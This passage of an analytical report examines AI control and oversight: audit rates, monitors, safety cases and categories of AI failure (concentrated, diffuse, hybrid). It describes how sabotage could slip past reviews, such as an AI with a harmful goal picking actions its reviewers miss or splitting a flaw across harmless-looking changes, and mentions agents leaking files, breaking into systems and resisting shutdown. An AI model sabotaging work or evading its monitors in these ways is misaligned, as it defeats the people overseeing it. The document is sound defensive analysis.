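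METR recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly 100% of Claude Code use, up from 10%. It also recommended using several different models for important reviews. A message that made one copy of Claude misbehave might also affect a monitor built on Claude.

The reviewers had access to unpublished evidence, but they weren't fully independent. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the 2026 review. METR reports that it rephrased one minor point to protect confidential information and that this didn't affect its main conclusions.

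### What the arguments would still need

To address joint failures, the company in the debate sketch would need to hold debates about whole series of papers as well as single ones. It could ask whether a year's papers together had given researchers a false picture. It could then test this method by planting misleading series of papers. Anthropic would need to test its monitoring similarly, by splitting harmless flaws between sessions.

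To cover medium-stakes errors, both arguments must count losses smaller than catastrophes. Suppose the company in the debate sketch asks 500 questions a year, and 1% of the resulting papers contain a serious mistake that debate misses. If the company builds a faulty tool because of each of those five papers, and each tool costs $2 million to replace, it loses $10 million a year. Under the main version of the fourth claim, this loss would be acceptable because that version covers only unacceptable harm. The version that counts losses of any size could include it, but would require estimates of ρ and ε′.

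Anthropic's February definition of sabotage includes innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. But the mitigation the company relies on most, the model's lack of bad goals, doesn't protect against mistakes. To cover these errors, Anthropic would need to report how often they happen, how much harm they do and how often checks stop them.

Slow failures are difficult for the debate sketch because judges may approve a research finding years before anyone learns that it was wrong. A useful test would be to hold debates about past research disputes using only the evidence available at the time, then compare the verdicts with what researchers later discovered. The disputes would have to be recent enough that the AI had not learned the outcomes in training.

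Anthropic would need to estimate F, R and P separately for each pathway. It could measure part of F by adding harmless marked examples to its training data and timing how long staff take to notice them. If staff took four months and the company began relying on the new model after two, an argument based on eventual discovery would fail.

### Why the developers limit the scope

Buhl and colleagues start with low-stakes research partly because an early system kept under careful conditions might help solve the alignment problems of later, more dangerous ones. They also hope to adapt their methods to high-stakes settings, and a precise argument with known gaps is easier to improve than a vague one that covers everything.

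Anthropic concentrates on catastrophes because it considers them the most serious risks, and addresses other harms through its usage policy and other research. It focuses on internal use because its models often get their most powerful access there first, and because sabotage there could have the greatest effect on later AI. The company acknowledges that nobody understands the full range of these risks well, and claims only that its eight pathways, together with others that the same mitigations would address, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk.

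These are sensible reasons for a developer to limit its own report, but they make the report less useful to its customers. In February, Anthropic had no monitoring designed to detect sabotage in outside use, beyond the ordinary ways for customers and researchers to report problems. Knowing that the risk of global catastrophe is low also gives the payroll company almost no evidence about whether an agent will pay 2,000 employers' staff correctly. The company needs its own safety case, based on its error rates, access limits and deadlines.

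The payroll company could borrow one good idea from Anthropic, which listed circumstances that would call its February assessment into doubt. For example, Anthropic would have to reconsider if fewer than 25 technical staff could see what a new model was doing in a setting where one of the pathways applied. It would also have to reconsider if AI did nearly all the work in a critical area of safety research and no expert routinely reviewed that work closely enough to find serious problems. The payroll company could set similar conditions for its number of agents, audit rate and review times, so that its safety case would expire when the oversight it describes no longer exists.

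## Whether two categories are enough

Anthropic's list of sabotage pathways doesn't include harm that takes a few easy actions, which is neither a rare, difficult attack nor a long run of poor work. The gap may be peculiar to that list, or it may come from thinking of failures as having only two kinds. There are at least four views on whether two are enough:

- Two kinds cover everything by definition, because a failure is either concentrated or not.
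- Two kinds cover everything only if each comes with a remedy that works, and hybrid failures defeat both remedies.
- The two kinds are ends of a scale, and failures in the middle need only intermediate settings of the same checks.
- One scale is too few, because it leaves out such things as whether people can reverse the damage and whether a reviewer can recognise a bad action alone.

### Complete by definition

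A failure can be neither concentrated nor diffuse, because a failure that isn't concentrated is diffuse only if each action matters little. Double-booking a surgeon, for example, matters too much to meet that condition.

A better argument is that Greenblatt and Roger's division covers the only three ways a single bad action can escape a random audit: the audit never selects it, the reviewers finish too late, or they approve it.

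However, people can catch an action and still not prevent the harm, as when OpenAI's staff received an alert on June 27 and let the test continue. There may also be no single bad action to catch. One reader asked Greenblatt and Roger what happens if a reviewer can see the problem only by looking at two actions together. Greenblatt and Roger could call this an auditing failure, since the reviewers approved both actions, but that label implies that better reviewers would help, and they would also approve both actions if they read them separately.

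Christiano's division and Greenblatt and Roger's also differ in purpose. Christiano's low-stakes assumption simplifies the alignment problem, whereas Greenblatt and Roger ask which technique would have prevented a failure. The two divisions overlap only partly:

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing failure | An AI gives slightly slanted advice for years, and reviewers approve it | An AI breaks into its developer's servers in steps that the best reviewers would approve |
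| Concentrated failure | Can't happen over a long enough period | An agent copies out secret files before anyone reviews what it did |

The break-in is hard to classify. It is a high-stakes failure, but lowering the stakes would not solve the problem, because reviewers would still approve every such break-in if they were frequent and nearly harmless. Greenblatt and Roger considered calling failures like this low-stakes, but they weren't sure what it would mean to lower the stakes.

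They also limited their claim to methods that resemble random audits. For other methods, they thought separating concentrated failures from the rest could still be useful, provided different techniques address each.

### Categories that come with remedies

Even when a failure is correctly categorised, a designer may not know which remedy to choose. In Greenblatt and Roger's example of ten bad actions, reviewers read one action in five and recognise one in four of the bad ones they read. If those chances are independent, either recognising every bad action they read or reading every action would raise the chance of catching at least one from about 40% to around 90%.

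So the failure is both an auditing failure and a concentrated one, and the choice of repair depends on price. Having the same reviewers read 80% of actions, four times as many as now, would work as well as perfect recognition. Perfect recognition is therefore worth paying for only if it costs no more than four times the current price per review.

The label becomes more useful when misses cluster. If all ten actions use the same trick, and there is a one-in-four chance that the reviewers know it, they will recognise either every bad action they read or none. If all ten happen in one session, and the audit draws whole sessions, it will include either all ten or none.

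| How misses occur | Chance of a catch now | With perfect recognition | With everything read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 40% | 89% | 94% |
| Reviewers know the trick or they don't | 22% | 89% | 25% |
| The audit draws the whole session or none of it | 19% | 20% | 94% |

A designer who assumes that each action is caught or missed independently could easily choose the wrong fix. Having reviewers read more does almost nothing if they don't know the trick, and improving their ability to recognize it helps just as little if the actions are all in one session.

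Whether misses cluster may depend on why the AI fails. Tech Policy Press' *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* describes a paper in which Anthropic researchers distinguish AI systems that coherently pursue the wrong goals from those that fail unpredictably, like a "hot mess". The researchers expect frontier systems to fail unpredictably, but the article calls for closer scrutiny of that claim. There is no particular reason for unpredictable errors to be the kinds that reviewers miss, so it is more plausible to assume that those misses are independent. An AI with a coherent harmful goal, however, could choose all ten actions from the kinds that its reviewers miss.

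Matching remedies to categories also matters because a remedy for one problem can make another worse. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a conference paper on the meanings of "AI alignment", separates harms from AI systems that are competent at the wrong things from harms caused by incompetence. Training a model to make fewer false statements reduces harms from incompetence, but people who worry about an AI takeover may object that it makes the model more capable. Oversight involves similar conflicts, since reviewing whole projects can reveal joint failures but delays the review of actions that do harm immediately.

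Defining categories by their remedies makes "hybrid" a name for whatever is left over. The two unsafe pieces of code need a reviewer who reads both, the surgeon's bookings need a screen, the aquifer needs an earlier warning, and the planted flaw needs repeated searches. Putting all four in one class doesn't help anyone choose among these remedies. A forum reader made a similar complaint about failures that aren't concentrated, which the reader thought would need quite different approaches. One example was an AI that advises a president and is biased towards military use of AI.

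If categories are defined by their remedies, a failure's category also changes whenever reviews get cheaper or faster. This is inconvenient for researchers comparing systems, but it suits a designer working within a budget.

### Intermediate settings

The idea of a scale has some support in the audit formula, which has no sharp break between few actions and many. If reviewers recognise every bad action they read, this is the audit rate they need for a 90% chance of catching at least one:

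| Bad actions | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 20 | 11% |
| 100 | 2.3% |

Greenblatt and Roger also found no clear number of actions or length of time at which a situation becomes low-stakes. If reviewers recognise one in every 1,000 bad actions they read, they have about a 10% chance of catching at least one after reading 100 and a 95% chance after reading 3,000. Both numbers count as "many", but review gives much protection only at 3,000.

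However, no audit rate is high enough for the two pieces of code if reviewers read them separately.

For medium-stakes errors, an intermediate level of review can combine the drawbacks of reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. If the fictional company whose agent changes customers' systems reviewed half the changes in advance, it would spend $5 million a month to prevent $2.5 million of harm. Costs and benefits both rise in proportion to the share of changes reviewed, so if the company only wants to prevent errors, the cheapest choice is always to review everything or nothing. Reviewing half makes sense only if the company also learns something from the reviews.

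The company did better by using a screen to pick out the riskiest 5% of changes. A defender of the scale could fairly describe this as combining its two ends, with advance checks for risky changes and random audits for the rest. But knowing where a failure falls on the scale doesn't help the company find the risky 5%.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, propose a scale with a middle class. They work at Apollo Research and divide loss of control over AI into three degrees:

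- Deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great harm and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. The estimates ran from $30 billion to $550 trillion. They put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, a figure they adapted from a US government threshold for events of national importance. They don't intend any of their boundaries to be exact.

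This middle class covers failures far larger than most hybrid ones. The fictional company could lose $75 million while collecting examples of its agent's errors and still be well within "deviation". A hospital or a software company needs to know which check to use, and it can't work that out from the total cost of a failure.

Stix and colleagues wanted to rate severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt) on separate scales. But few of the scenarios included much about persistence, so they used the same economic estimate for both. Their graph therefore can't distinguish a small harm that nobody can stop from a large one that can be stopped quickly. They acknowledge that severity and persistence can differ, but think the two are close enough for these 12 scenarios.

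### More than one dimension

Suppose an AI can do $1 million of harm in ten actions, by deleting customer records, leaking them, or adding ten lines of code that are dangerous only together. In each case, an audit of a random 10% of actions has a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten. That is probably good enough for deletions if the company has backups. If the AI is leaking records, the audit comes too late to recover what has already leaked. If it is adding code, the reviewer approves the line because it is harmless on its own.

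Counting actions doesn't distinguish these cases, which is good evidence that a single scale is not enough. The deletions and the leaks differ in reversibility, which Anthropic's August report already uses to sort threats. The code differs from both in whether a reviewer can recognise the failure from a single action.

The framework in Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) covers only catastrophes, and divides them first by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If control is recoverable, the response depends on whether the loss was accidental or the AI was working against people. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading in a falling stock market. For a hostile AI, he recommends escalating measures that people keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because such an AI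 can adapt or leave dormant copies of itself.

This is a strong argument for asking about intent, since the answer changes what people should do. But Gruetzemacher counts both fast, uncontrolled interactions between agents and the gradual disempowerment of humanity as accidental. A circuit breaker makes sense for agents that are rapidly draining a power grid, but it is hard to see when one should trip during decades of growing dependence on AI. A more detailed division can therefore still group together failures that need different remedies.

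He also accepts that the classes can overlap. The attack on Hugging Face was far too small for his framework, but it combined unplanned coordination, which he treats as a sign of an accident, with agents that knowingly broke into another company's systems. His framework doesn't cover detection, so it can't replace a classification built around audits.

One of his most useful points is that people can change whether a failure is recoverable. For example, physical shutdown controls that only people can operate might make an otherwise impossible recovery possible, though very costly. Designers should therefore ask what would make the damage reversible before accepting that it is permanent.

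Other recent proposals start from causes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a safety engineering method for finding ways that people's control of a system can break down. It describes each case by the stage of the system's life, the hazard, the control that failed and the causes. Its cases include people restricting a system at the wrong time because they are uncertain about its abilities, and an AI resisting being shut down. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* derives six mechanisms from recorded incidents and divides them into intentional harm, such as misuse, and unintentional harm, such as AI failures.

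Descriptions like these are useful for investigating an incident, but they produce too many classes for planning. Five yes-or-no properties make 32 combinations, and ten make 1,024, more than twice the number of records in the Agent Incident Registry, so most of those classes would contain no incidents to learn from. A designer can avoid this by asking about several properties but grouping the answers by remedy, as the sorting questions do.

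### Why researchers might keep two

Christiano thought that researchers need clean subproblems, because solving one is progress, and if they get stuck on one, they would probably have got stuck on the full problem anyway. Without a subproblem, he found it easy to give up on every idea because it didn't solve everything at once. He claimed only that the alignment problem splits approximately into low stakes and catastrophes, and said that he could define the low-stakes part but not quite the catastrophic part.

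One reader joked that physics research could also be split into low stakes and handling catastrophes. Almost any field could be divided this way, but a discussion with another reader produced a better defence of the low-stakes assumption, which is that it concerns an AI's situation and not the AI itself. If researchers assume that an AI is trying to do what people want, a poor training method can look good because they have assumed that the hard part is already solved. If they assume low stakes, the method still has to produce good behaviour. Christiano agreed that this might be the main reason he liked the assumption, though he noted that it doesn't completely rule out cheating.

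"Hybrid failure" is too broad to give researchers a starting point comparable to the other two categories, because it doesn't establish what they may assume. Some specific kinds of hybrid failure do. UK AISI's work on unexploitable search isolates the problem of an AI that exploits choices its overseer doesn't care about, and the theorems about asking a mentor isolate irreversible errors. The need for well-defined subproblems is therefore a good reason to reject a vague third category, but not to reject more specific ones.

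Extra categories may bring no new techniques, which is another argument for keeping only two. The screen that helps with medium-stakes errors is the same cheap monitor that Greenblatt and Roger recommended for catching sampling failures. Reading two pieces of code together is an audit that covers more code at once, and searching old code again is a repeated audit. Holding a release gives reviewers more time, which they also lack in a latency failure. This argument is largely right about the techniques, but an organisation still has to realise that it needs them.

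### Who is responsible for the middle

If the payroll company had used only the two usual remedies, it would have spent $165,000 a month on random audits and approval for irreversible actions. The other $53,000 in its budget pays for reading the login and payment code together, holding and staging releases, and keeping records for later searches. Without these measures, a flaw split between two harmless-looking changes would get past both the auditors and the people who approve dangerous actions, even if both teams did their jobs well.

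OpenAI's missed warnings before the attack on Hugging Face fell into a similar gap between teams.

Weak protection against hybrid failures can matter more than weak protection against concentrated or diffuse ones. Suppose 40% of a company's serious failures are concentrated, 40% are diffuse and 20% are hybrid. The company stops 90% of the concentrated and diffuse failures but only 10% of the hybrid ones. Then 26% of all failures get through, and more than two-thirds of those are hybrid.

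| Change | Share of all failures that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Stop 99% of concentrated and diffuse failures | 19% |
| Stop half of hybrid failures | 18% |

Here, stopping half the hybrid failures does slightly more good than making the usual checks ten times as reliable. If only 2% of failures were hybrid, improving the usual checks would do much more good. Nobody has measured the real proportions, and a company that records only two kinds of failure can't measure its own.

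Two categories can also make people think the work is further along than it is. One of Christiano's readers later declared low-stakes alignment solved, while admitting that nobody was close to a formal proof. Buhl and colleagues tried to write out a safety argument for a low-stakes use and judged that the argument was not strong with current techniques. Even if Christiano's reader were right, the payroll company would need someone to check whether its use of AI was low-stakes.

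The company can keep both categories and make one person responsible for failures that fit neither. That person would need access to both teams' records and the authority to change the unit of review, delay a release or order a new search. The company can probably drop the role if it never leads them to buy or change a check.
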